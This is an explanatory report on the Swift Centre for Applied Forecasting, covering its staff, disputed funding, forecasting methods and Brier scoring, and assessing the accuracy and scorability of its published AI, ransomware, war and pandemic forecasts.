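# The Swift Centre's Published AI Forecasts and Their Accuracy

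## What the Swift Centre does and how a forecast is scored

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is a British organisation that estimates the probability of future events. It uses judgmental forecasting, in which people with a good record of prediction study a question, debate it and settle on a percentage, rather than fitting a statistical model to past data. The centre publishes some of its forecasts, on subjects such as wars, epidemics and artificial intelligence, and makes others for paying clients, including governments, companies and AI laboratories.

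### People and work

Michael Story, a superforecaster who had worked at Good Judgment, incorporated the centre in March 2022. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran. The project won a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they recruited thousands of volunteers, named the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters" and had them work in teams the following year. The term now also covers people who qualified later by a similar standard.

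Forecasting tournaments reveal who is good at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 7/11/22* (2022), a blog post from the months after the Swift Centre's launch, presented the centre as a way to use that talent by offering a standing team of good forecasters to people who need forecasts. The centre's first two public reports dealt with monkeypox and Ukraine. Its author note at UnHerd, a British online magazine which publishes its work, describes a panel of Good Judgment superforecasters and financial professionals. Its exhibitor's entry for London Tech Week adds former diplomats, military veterans, AI researchers and winners of prizes such as The Economist's annual forecasting tournament. Both descriptions are the centre's own, and neither gives any individual's score.

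James Newport, the centre's executive director, says he has led its projects with the UK government and on AI security, after holding several posts at the Treasury and serving as head of strategy at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. His master's dissertation at University College London tested experimentally whether Bayesian reasoning could improve British officials' forecasts. Newport was also head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, and co-wrote its proposal *A Narrow Path*. His public position on AI policy may matter to readers of the centre's AI forecasts, although the probabilities come from a team.

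The Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* mention a commission from Google DeepMind and describe two other client projects in a little more detail. For Metrea, an aerospace company with business in a volatile region, the centre's forecasters formed a temporary team with the company's analysts and wrote a risk report. For the Open Nuclear Network, which had convened a conference of technical experts, the centre's staff ran a workshop in which the experts supplied the estimates. A "Swift Centre forecast" made for a client may therefore rest partly or wholly on the judgment of people outside the panel, in which case the client would learn little from the panel's public score.

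### The dispute over funding

Accounts of the centre's funding conflict. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the FTX Foundation, announced $2 million for the centre's launch. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022), the money was to cover a director's salary and a team of expert forecasters, who would forecast trends from charts on the statistics website Our World in Data and other matters bearing on the long-term future. *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* (2022), a topic page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, reports that the centre "has received $2 million" from the fund. The page cites the fund's update, so it is not independent evidence.

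Newport disputed a similar claim in 2026. A forecaster named Marcus had written, in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, that the Good Judgment Project and the Swift Centre had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Newport replied underneath that the centre "has not received millions in funding" and had earned most of its money from direct projects with organisations. Marcus answered that the claim came from totals in the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and promised a correction.

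Open Philanthropy is on record as recommending two awards, $200,000 for forecasting workshops for UK policymakers, with a public report to follow, and $115,200 for forecasts about alternative proteins. They total $315,200, well short of millions. Newport does not mention the Future Fund's $2 million in the reply, and the conflict between that figure and the denial remains unresolved.

### How the team makes a forecast

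The centre's public account of its method is short. The Swift Centre reports that forecasters in the DeepMind project wrote up their analysis on a shared online platform, where the client could read it, ask questions and clarify what it meant during the work. The Open Nuclear Network workshop began with some forecasting principles and calibration exercises, after which the experts gave their estimates. In calibration exercises, people typically answer factual questions, state how sure they are and then see how often they were right.

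The case studies do not include a rule for combining several people's percentages into one, and the choice of rule can matter a good deal. The Good Judgment Project, for example, combined its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremized" the result, moving it away from 50%, on the theory that each person has only part of the available information and is therefore too cautious.

The Swift Centre has planned to explain its forecasts from the start, and the Future Fund's grant put particular emphasis on the "why" behind each estimate. An UnHerd article by Newport (2026) gives the forecasters' reasoning on whether an AI system will exceed 85% in 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles. A small company had just reached 54% by adding a layer of software on top of existing models. Some of the centre's forecasters reasoned that if an add-on could double performance in months, developers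 could close the gap by training the same techniques into the models. Others replied that the easy gains had already been made and that the last thirty points were a harder kind of problem. Readers can check both arguments as evidence comes in, which they could not do if given only a percentage.

The centre favours conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Newport has argued that anyone who chooses a policy is predicting both what the world will be like and what difference the policy will make, which helps to explain the preference. An ordinary forecast deals with the state of the world. To learn about the policy's effect, a minister needs one forecast that assumes the government acts and another that assumes it does not. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, made a similar observation in the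 comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. In the institute's experience, decision-makers often get the most help from conditional forecasts about policies, such as how far a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

These forecasts are harder to check. In a hypothetical case, a team puts 60% on a company building a data centre in Wales by 2028 if Parliament passes a planning bill, and 20% if Parliament rejects it. If the bill passes, anyone can compare the 60% with what the company has done by 2028, but nobody can check the 20%, because nobody will see what the company would have done after a rejection. Forecasters treat such a question as void and leave it out of the score. The forty-point gap between the two forecasts, which is what the minister wanted to know, therefore cannot be tested directly.

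The team could avoid this problem by forecasting that Parliament passes the bill *and* the company builds. If the bill has an even chance of passing, that joint probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the question always resolves. But a poor score might then result from misjudging Parliament rather than the company. The forty-point gap is also not necessarily the effect of the bill, because Parliament might be more likely to pass it in a boom, when the company would have built anyway.

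Forecasts conditional on unlikely events add very little to a track record because they can be scored only if those events happen. If each condition has a 10% chance, about nine in ten of the forecasts will never be scored.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

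If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it does not happen, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If it does happen, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The table also has a column for the average score of a forecaster whose percentages are exactly right, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens | Average score if the percentage is right |
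|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best strategy, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper". If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 10% and reports it can expect a score of 0.09. Reporting zero to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.10, and hedging at 30% raises it to 0.13. If the gap weren't squared, the same person could get a better expected score by misreporting, because reporting 10% would give 0.18 and reporting zero would give 0.10.

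The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), depends on the question, not the forecaster. It is large when the outcome is a toss-up and small when the outcome is nearly certain, so a person can earn a low average by answering easy questions. An average such as the centre's for 2025 means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers. Kučinskas and colleagues report that superforecasters average 0.086 on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by AI systems, but that figure is adjusted for difficulty and cannot be compared with averages on other sets of questions. Older scores can also mislead, because the Good Judgment Project used the original form of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so comes out exactly twice as high.

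Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 10% happen about 10% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Judging this takes many forecasts, since one event that happens after a 10% forecast proves almost nothing. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If ten of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another forecaster, who gives 50% to twenty questions that include all ten events and 0% to the other eighty, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.05, by identifying which events were more likely.

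A forecast can be scored this way only if it gives a numerical probability. In the UnHerd article, Newport recalls that the centre "correctly forecasted" that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war in 2025. A forecaster who had put the chance of war at 5% and one who had put it at 45% could both make that claim, but they would score 0.0025 and 0.2025. The same article describes the chance of a private company achieving net energy gain from fusion in 2026 as "low", which also cannot be scored.

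### Accuracy and usefulness

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* mainly argues that a forecast can be accurate and still change nothing. Marcus, who wrote it, had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and did not deny that some people forecast well. Marcus objected that effective altruist funders had put nearly $100 million into forecasting but could not name decisions it had clearly improved, whereas the same movement could point to hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria. Marcus saw forecasting as a tool without a problem to solve, which survives because people enjoy it. Marcus added that if forecasts were that valuable, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they had paid for platforms and tools instead.

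Newport conceded much of this, writing that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to platforms and research. Newport disagreed about applied work, citing projects with leading AI laboratories, advice to a UK minister's team on a central policy, and a forthcoming secondment to an influential decision-making committee. Elsewhere Newport has argued that most of the benefit comes from the process of forecasting rather than the percentage it produces. People have to state their assumptions and weigh their information openly, and the later check on accuracy keeps them honest.

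Some independent support for this came from a commenter who is a superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting. While investigating a grant to a security think tank, the commenter found that almost everyone interviewed valued having to frame useful questions and bring out critical disagreements, and saw good forecasts as something like a by-product. The commenter also doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

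The Brier score does not reflect how much depends on a forecast. Moving from 63% to 65% on an event that happens improves the score by 0.014. Moving from 15% to 5% on an event that does not happen improves it by 0.020. The two improvements are similar in size, but the second would reverse the decision of a company that had resolved to evacuate its staff if the probability reached 10%.

Newport's examples are weak evidence. They show that powerful institutions want the centre's advice, but Newport could not give specifics when pressed on its work with AI laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also cited confidentiality, but gave one public example: the institute's forecasts that AI systems would soon outgrow most existing tests had helped prompt a call by Coefficient Giving for better ones. Marcus's demand for demonstrably better decisions is fair but hard to meet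 without knowing what a minister or a company would otherwise have done. Another commenter in the thread, who works on forecasting in the social sciences, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

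## The AI forecasts, their dates and their outcomes

The AI forecasts in the table below come from three Swift Centre projects: an April 2025 report on ransomware, an article about what to watch in 2026, and five forecasts for a policy-writing competition in spring 2026. The centre has done other work on AI, so the table may be incomplete. None of the forecasts has a settled Brier score. Where the centre gave a percentage, the last column shows the score for each possible outcome.

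| Question | Published | Forecast | Deadline | Resolution source | Status | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks reported to the NCSC in a year | April 2025 (page undated) | 341 (80% interval 276–431) | 30 August 2025 | NCSC annual review | Deadline passed; outcome missing here | Does not apply to a count |
| An AI model solves 30% of Cybench unguided | April 2025 | 39% | Before 30 August 2025 | Cybench leaderboard | Deadline passed; outcome missing here | 0.15 if no, 0.37 if yes |
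| Reported attacks, if a model does so | April 2025 | 353 (286–446) | 30 August 2025 | Both of the above | Void if no model did | Does not apply to a count |
| Ransomware disables critical infrastructure for seven days | April 2025 | 13% | Before 30 August 2025 | None named | Needs judgement | 0.02 if no, 0.76 if yes |
| Average UK ransom payment | April 2025 | £976,000 (£649,000–£1.6 million) | 2025 | None named | Unresolvable without an agreed source | Does not apply to an amount |
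| OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX lists its shares | 6 January 2026 | No percentage | End of 2026 | Stock exchange records | Unscorable | None |
| An AI system exceeds 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 6 January 2026 | No percentage | End of 2026 | Benchmark results | Unscorable | None |
| A Chinese open model beats Western closed models on time horizon | 6 January 2026 | No percentage | End of 2026 | METR | Unscorable | None |
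| Tesla delivers an Optimus robot to a paying customer | 6 January 2026 | No percentage | End of 2026 | None named | Unscorable | None |
| Five competition forecasts | Spring 2026 | Missing here | About August 2027 to February 2028 | Missing here | Open | None yet |

### Counting ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. Some attackers also steal files and threaten to release them. In its annual reviews, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, has given the number of ransomware attacks reported to it. The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* cover the year from September 2024 to August 2025. The page is undated, but its chart links contain a timestamp for 24 April 2025, which fits the forecasters' remark that two-thirds of the year had gone.

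The team's central estimate was 341 reports, with an 80% chance that the number would fall between 276 and 431. The NCSC had published absolute figures for only two years, 297 and then 317. Before that it had described only relative changes, from which one forecaster worked out that reports had risen about ninefold between 2019 and 2021 and then probably levelled off. The increase from 297 to 317 was 6.7%, and the same percentage increase again would give 338. The team had more or less extended the trend, so a count near 341 would be weak evidence of skill.

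The forecasters were also partly estimating something that had already happened, because organisations had presumably made most of the year's reports by late April. The NCSC had not yet published a total.

The centre summarised the forecast as a "modest increase", although the interval extends well below the previous year's count of 317. If the team's uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a one-in-three chance of a count below 317. The top of the interval is 90 above the central estimate and the bottom is 65 below it, because some forecasters saw a real chance of rapid growth.

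The Brier score works for yes-or-no events, so a count needs another measure. The simplest check is whether the NCSC's figure falls inside the team's 80% interval, but one hit or miss proves little, since a perfectly calibrated team would miss one time in five. Statisticians also use an interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. Lower scores are better, and for an 80% interval the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end. The team's interval is 155 wide, so a count of 400 would score 155 and a count of 450 would score 155 + 190 = 345. A more cautious range of 200 to 600 would score 400 in both cases.

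A forecast of no change, which would be 317, is a sensible benchmark for the central estimate. The team's estimate of 341 is closer than 317 to the NCSC's figure only if that figure is 330 or more.

This part of the forecast can be clearly resolved if the NCSC's 2025 annual review includes a figure calculated on the same basis as the earlier two. The agency's totals for all cyber incidents can't be used instead because they include other kinds of attack. The figure would count reports rather than attacks, so it would rise if more victims came forward, even if criminal activity stayed the same.

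### Whether AI made attacks easier

The forecasters considered whether geopolitics or technology might disturb the trend. One doubted that the war in Ukraine mattered much, since the numbers had apparently levelled off around the time of the invasion. AI seemed a more likely cause of growth. Another forecaster expected it to help attackers more than defenders. A third cited an interview in which Amazon's chief cybersecurity officer said that cyberattacks of all kinds across the internet had risen from about 100 million a day early in 2024 to about 750 million by November. The officer attributed the increase to generative AI, which lets people without programming skills write malicious code and phishing emails.

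That is a 7.5-fold rise in less than a year, while ransomware reports to the NCSC rose by 7% in the year to August 2024. The periods only partly overlap, but the contrast suggests that a large rise in attempted attacks need not produce many more serious ones. Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive when it published *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, called the use of AI in cyberattacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and expected it to enhance threats such as ransomware without transforming the overall risk in the near term.

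The centre used Cybench scores as a stand-in for whether AI makes attacks easier, which is hard to turn into a question with a definite answer. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an AI model has to retrieve a specific piece of data from a server. The best model on its leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, had solved nine exercises (22.5%) without human guidance. The team gave a 39% chance that some model would reach twelve (30%) before 30 August 2025, with estimates ranging from 20% to 55%.

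The 39% at least partly reflects doubt that the leaderboard would be updated in time, rather than doubt about AI progress. One forecaster was 95% sure that a capable enough model would exist by August, but gave only 45% to the question as written, because the leaderboard's maintainers did not seem to update it regularly. Those figures imply about a 47% chance that the leaderboard would show such a model in time if one existed (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

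The leaderboard makes this the clearest of the yes-or-no questions to resolve, but the score would partly measure how well the team had guessed the maintainers' habits in adding models. A "no" would score 0.15, which looks respectable, even if several models had passed the threshold and nobody had added them. A "yes" would score 0.37, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%.

The team also estimated the number of ransomware reports if a model did reach 30%. The central estimate rose only from 341 to 353. The Swift Centre did not give a figure for a year in which no model reached 30%, but it can be roughly calculated from the others. If 341 is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, then 0.39 × 353 + 0.61 × *x* = 341, and *x* is about 333. (Central estimates do not average exactly, so this is an approximation.) The expected difference between the two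 cases is therefore about 20 reports, or 6%.

The forecasters had practical reasons for expecting such a small gap. Most of the year was already over, and a model might pass 30% only a few days before the deadline, leaving criminals no time to use it. One forecaster also thought the condition would mainly reflect how motivated the Cybench team was to update its leaderboard. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI has little effect on ransomware in general, and the centre limited its own reassurance to the short period. The outcome could hardly test the gap, because the intervals around 341 and 353 overlap almost entirely.

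### Critical infrastructure and ransom payments

The team put the chance that ransomware would bring down critical national infrastructure for seven days or more at 13%, with estimates ranging from 4% to 25%. In the UK, critical national infrastructure covers thirteen sectors, including energy, health, transport and food. The forecasters started from six earlier attacks. One was the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted at least 80 NHS hospital trusts over a week and caused patients to lose 19,000 appointments. The others included later attacks on Royal Mail and an NHS laboratory system. One forecaster thought that only four of the six met the definition, which is about one every two years and gives roughly a 17% chance in four months. Another counted all six and arrived at 22.8%. Others gave much lower estimates, because a seven-day outage is very long and only the most prominent cases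 would become public.

A team that disagrees about which past events count will probably disagree about a new one too. One forecaster asked what source would be used to resolve the question, since the NCSC's 2024 review had no figures on downtime. The same forecaster complained that it was unclear how many organisations counted as critical infrastructure.

A ransomware attack on Marks & Spencer created a hard case almost at once. The retailer, which sells food as well as clothes, suspended online orders on 25 April 2025 and did not resume them until 10 June. Food is one of the thirteen sectors, and the suspension lasted more than six weeks, but the shops stayed open and the attack had begun before the date on the centre's charts. "No" is the better reading, since people could still buy the food, but someone who counted any long disruption at a large food retailer would answer "yes". The team's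 score would be 0.02 on one reading and 0.76 on the other. Because the score depends so heavily on the definition, it would mean little unless someone other than the centre made the ruling and explained it.

The forecast of ransom payments is even harder to resolve, because the centre named no source for the final figure. The team expected an average UK payment of £976,000, with an 80% interval from £649,000 to £1.6 million. According to one forecaster, the average had fallen from £1.5 million in 2023 to £870,000 in 2024. There are few payments in any year, so a single very large one can move the average. Two surveys of different victims could easily give averages on opposite sides of the interval.

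The forecasters also considered how the average would change if the number of attacks rose above or fell below 317, and they disagreed about the direction. Some reasoned that more attacks would mean smaller victims and so lower payments, especially if AI made small targets worth the effort. Another started from the same reasoning but expected a modest increase, having noticed that attacks and payments had risen together. Most thought the connection was slight.

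### Questions for 2026 without percentages

The next AI questions in the table come from the January 2026 UnHerd article, in which Newport listed ten developments for the year. Four concern AI companies, AI models or robots. The article gives the forecasters' arguments without percentages, so nobody can score it. Newport presented the ten developments as "underrated and worth watching", and they are perhaps better read as a watch list than as forecasts.

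Newport asked whether "any, or all" of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would sell shares to the public for the first time in 2026, which would have been ambiguous even if the forecasters had given percentages. If each company had a 40% chance and the three decisions were independent, the chance of at least one listing would be 78% and the chance of all three would be 6%. The forecasters thought that all three might list while investors were still excited about AI and space travel, but they doubted whether the markets could supply enough capital. Their reasoning gives some indication of how likely they thought it was that all three would list, but very little of how likely they thought it was that at least one would.

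The question about ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, has a definite threshold. Newport gave the average human score as 60–65% and described 85% as the level generally associated with artificial general intelligence on this test. But to be scorable, the question would also have to specify who must verify the result and whether a system built on other companies' models counts.

Another question was whether a Chinese company would release an open model that beats closed Western ones on "time horizon". METR, an AI evaluation organisation, uses this measure to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. Newport argued that a Chinese lead would undermine the assumption that export controls and superior talent keep American companies ahead. To resolve the question, METR would have to test the Chinese model,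 and somebody would have to decide whether it must beat the best Western model available at the time or only some Western models. METR's estimates also have wide margins of error, so a narrow lead might not be real.

Newport also asked whether Tesla would deliver its humanoid robot, Optimus, to paying customers. The forecasters were sceptical that businesses and households would adopt humanoid robots on a large scale in 2026, and thought trials in Tesla's own factories were more likely than general sale. This does not answer the question, because delivery to just one paying customer would make the answer "yes".

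### Five forecasts for a policy competition

In February 2026 the Swift Centre announced a competition in which entrants would turn one of its AI forecasts into a short policy paper for a government minister. It promised five forecasts, with the team's detailed reasoning, about events in the following 18 to 24 months. The topics were how autonomously AI systems can act, changes to UK finance and IT jobs, a possible "AI bubble" in the markets, G20 countries' decisions on weapons that act without human control, and biological threats that language models make easier. According to the Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the five forecasts and the 29 submitted papers are on a public dashboard. This account does not include the exact questions and percentages.

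All five forecasts should still be open, because the earliest deadlines fall around August 2027. Some will probably be easier to resolve than others. Official statistics cover jobs in finance and IT, and share prices are public. The forecast about biological threats is much harder. One of the papers is about preventing deaths in an outbreak that people attribute to a language model. If the forecast concerns the same event, someone will have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate or accidental and that the model's help made a difference. Governments could take years to do so, or keep the findings secret.

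The question about autonomous weapons is similar to a 2025 question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. There, 17 people forecast when a G20 country would first deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their median date was May 2031, and they gave a 25% chance of a date before 26 April 2029, which implies a lower chance by early 2028, when the centre's period ends. But a government can decide to allow such weapons well before it deploys any, so the two forecasts may concern different events and would not necessarily conflict if they differed.

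The centre kept the questions "fairly high level" to give entrants freedom in interpreting the consequences. This suits a policy-writing exercise, but it could make the forecasts hard to score unless the dashboard also has precise resolution criteria.

### What confidential work leaves out

Google DeepMind hired the centre to forecast features of its AI models, as Astral Codex Ten reported. This account leaves those forecasts unscored.

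Outsiders cannot score unpublished forecasts made for clients. They would need the exact question, the percentage, and proof that the forecasters gave both before the outcome was known. When the client is an AI laboratory, the outcome may also be secret. For example, only the laboratory can check a forecast of how an unreleased model will perform on an internal test.

Clients may also change the outcome by acting on a forecast. Suppose forecasters tell a laboratory there is a 40% chance that its next model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and the laboratory changes the training as a result. If the finished model is harmless, the forecast will look too high, although it may have been right when the forecasters made it and useful because the laboratory responded.

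Confidentiality also affects how well the public forecasts represent the rest, because the centre and its clients choose which ones to release. If a team makes 200 forecasts and publishes 20, the score on the 20 is a fair guide to the rest only if the choice had nothing to do with difficulty or success. There is no evidence that the centre holds back its failures. In an UnHerd article, Newport recalls several successes from 2025 and no misses, which is normal for a magazine article, but readers can't work out a success rate from it.

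A client could reduce the problem without revealing its secrets by letting the centre publish its average score and the number of questions. Readers would still have to trust the arithmetic and could not tell whether the questions had been easy. An independent body could instead hold the forecasts sealed and open them once they were no longer sensitive. For work on AI models, that might be only a year or two later, after the laboratory had released the model and published its test results.

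## How accurate the record is, and how it compares

The Swift Centre scored its own public forecasts for 2025 in a review called *2025 - A Year in Review*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports an average Brier score of 0.115 on 13 resolved forecasts and compares it with the 0.25 that would result from always answering 50%. This comparison is valid only if the centre used the modern form of the score. The older form doubles every score, so if the centre used that one, the comparable figure would be about 0.058. Readers would need to check the review itself to find out which form the centre used.

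The wiki lists three clear successes. The centre expected that India and Pakistan would not fight a major war, that H5N1 bird flu would not cause a human pandemic, and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. None of these forecasts concerns AI. But the wiki doesn't list all 13 questions, and the centre may have counted its forecast about AI hacking scores, which had a deadline in August 2025. The number of AI questions among the 13 is therefore unknown, and 0.115 does not measure the centre's accuracy on AI.

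The centre's main error was on liquefied natural gas, and the wiki's two accounts of it are hard to reconcile. According to the first, the centre underestimated how much gas prices would rise because it did not foresee a fall in Chinese imports, but weaker demand from a large buyer would normally hold prices down. According to the second, the forecasters assumed 3.7% growth after a 2.8% rebound in 2024. Those figures look more like growth in trade volume, in which case the centre probably expected too much growth rather than too little.

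### The successes in detail

Two of the three successes have published percentages. Swift Centre's *Bird Flu* gave a 4.5% chance of at least 10,000 confirmed cases of human-to-human spread in 2025, and about a 14% chance of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. Neither happened, so the forecasts score 0.002 and 0.020.

The India-Pakistan forecast appeared in UnHerd (2025) on 5 May, after militants had killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. The team gave an 8.5% chance that the two countries' forces would clash with "at least 100 uniformed casualties" before 15 May, with estimates ranging from 2% to 28%. Fighting broke out two days after publication. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) puts the death toll at around 70, counting both soldiers and civilians, before a ceasefire on 10 May. The two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first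 time since both became nuclear powers.

If "casualties" means deaths, the answer is "no" and the forecast scores 0.007. But the word usually includes the wounded. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will hostilities between Pakistan and India result in at least 100 total uniformed casualties*, an almost identically worded question about the following months, explicitly counted both deaths and injuries. If the wounded count, the May fighting could have passed 100 casualties, in which case the centre's forecast would score 0.84. The forecasters seem to have had deaths in mind, since they worked from earlier conflicts in which "fatalities reached three digits", so "no" is the fairer ruling. If this was one of the 13 questions, a "yes" ruling would raise the year's average from 0.115 to about 0.18.

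The same article made a bolder forecast about the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the water of a river system shared by India and Pakistan. India had suspended the treaty after the attack. The team gave a 67% chance that the two countries would fully restore it by the end of 2025 if the fighting stayed below the threshold. This forecast would score 0.11 if the treaty was restored and 0.45 if it was still suspended, so it could affect the centre's average far more than its correct forecast about the war.

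The centre's average penalty of 0.115 over 13 questions gives a total of about 1.5. The penalties for the two bird flu forecasts and the war forecast add up to 0.03. If all three were in the review, almost all of the total came from the other ten questions, and the wiki has much less information about those.

### How much luck is in thirteen forecasts

If a team gives 13 unrelated events a 10% chance each, and 10% is exactly right, its average score still depends heavily on how many of the events happen.

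| Events that happen | Chance of this | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.010 |
| One | 37% | 0.072 |
| Two | 24% | 0.133 |
| Three or more | 13% | 0.195 or worse |

This team has made no mistakes, but it still has a 38% chance of scoring 0.133 or worse. Suppose a second team also answers 10% every time, but the events really have a 20% chance of happening. The second team has underestimated the risk by half, and it still has a 23% chance of scoring 0.072 or better. The worse team could easily get the better score in a single year.

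A forecaster who answered 10% to all 13 questions without studying them would have scored better than the centre's 0.115 if only one of the events happened, and worse if two did. Without knowing how many of the events happened, nobody can tell whether 0.115 reflects skill. The wiki calls the result excellent and cites it as evidence of strong calibration on unlikely, high-impact events, but an average over 13 questions can't support those claims.

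For questions like these, luck typically moves the average by about 0.07 in either direction. Reducing that to 0.02 would take roughly 150 unrelated questions. Question sets larger than the centre's can also mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose forecasts contain a good deal of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

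Real questions are often related, so a small set provides even less independent evidence than its size suggests. For example, in its October 2022 forecasts on Ukraine, in UnHerd (2022), the centre's team estimated the chances of a nuclear detonation, of Ukraine retaking each of four cities, of Russia losing each of two pairs of regions, of either president leaving office, and of an attempted coup against Vladimir Putin. None of the ten events happened by the deadlines in early 2023.

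| Event | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 0.504 |
| Ukraine retakes Melitopol | 48% | 0.230 |
| Ukraine retakes Chaplynka | 44% | 0.194 |
| Russia loses Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions | 31% | 0.096 |
| Ukraine retakes Mariupol | 21% | 0.044 |
| Russia loses Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% | 0.032 |
| Attempted coup against Putin | 15% | 0.023 |
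| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | 9% | 0.008 |
| Volodymyr Zelenskyy leaves office | 5% | 0.003 |

The average score is 0.114, and its closeness to the 2025 figure is a coincidence. Answering 10% to every question would have scored 0.01. But six of the questions depended on whether Ukraine's autumn offensive would keep its pace, and those six account for 96% of the total. The team made roughly one misjudgement, which was counted six times. If the offensive had kept its pace, the same forecasts might have looked prescient.

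Calling something unlikely is also weak evidence of skill when most people already think so. Astral Codex Ten was more interested in the centre's forecast that global coal consumption would stay high, because superforecasters rarely disagree openly with the mainstream view. A few successes of that kind would be better evidence of skill than a larger number of correct forecasts that a war or pandemic was unlikely.

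### Why averages from different questions cannot be ranked

The centre panel's score of 0.115 is not directly comparable with scores from the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, because the centre answered different questions, which may have been harder or easier. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model then tested, both better than the panel's score.

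A group's average score can change with the set of questions it covers. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noticed that the post gave Metaculus an overall score of 0.126, while the site's track record page now showed 0.092 for what seemed to be the same period. The commenter came close to the older figure, at 0.124, only by excluding every question that had resolved after March 2021. The centre's 0.115 lies between the post's figure and the track record page's, so whether it is better than the Metaculus average depends on which questions the reader includes.

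A matched question avoids this problem. Both groups forecast on the same date whether the same event will happen by the same deadline, and one ruling settles the question for both. The forecast date matters because later forecasters have seen more news and less time remains for the event to happen.

### The nuclear forecasts of October 2022

In autumn 2022, Russia was losing ground in Ukraine and Putin had talked about nuclear weapons. Several groups estimated the nuclear risk at almost the same time, so their forecasts offer the most promising comparison with the centre's early work. One group was Samotsvety (2022), a small team of tournament winners and successful prediction-market traders, whose report also listed some Metaculus forecasts.

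| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 | 9.1% |
| Samotsvety | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One month | 5.3% |
| Samotsvety | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One year | 16% |
| Metaculus | Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | Rest of 2022 | 7% |
| Metaculus | Deliberate detonation that kills someone | To the end of 2023 | 7% |
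| Metaculus | Non-test detonation that kills someone | To the end of 2023 | 12% |

Samotsvety's forecast is much higher than the centre's mostly because it covers a longer period. If the risk had stayed constant, the centre's 9.1% over about six and a half months would be equivalent to 16% over a year, which is Samotsvety's figure. But Samotsvety put about a third of the year's risk in the first month. Spreading the rest evenly over the other eleven months gives roughly 11% by the end of April, two points above the centre's forecast. Astral Codex Ten warned at the time that the different periods ruled out a direct comparison, but guessed that Samotsvety was a little higher.

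The forecasts also cover different events. Some of Samotsvety's forecasters thought Russia might begin with a demonstration, such as a blast over the Black Sea. If such a blast killed nobody, two of the Metaculus questions would resolve "no", while Samotsvety would probably have counted it as use. The centre would have had to decide whether the blast was in Europe and whether it was an act of hostility. Metaculus users also gave 7% and 12% to two events that differ mainly in whether an accidental detonation counts. Accidents are unlikely to explain the whole five-point gap, so part of it probably reflects who answered each question and when.

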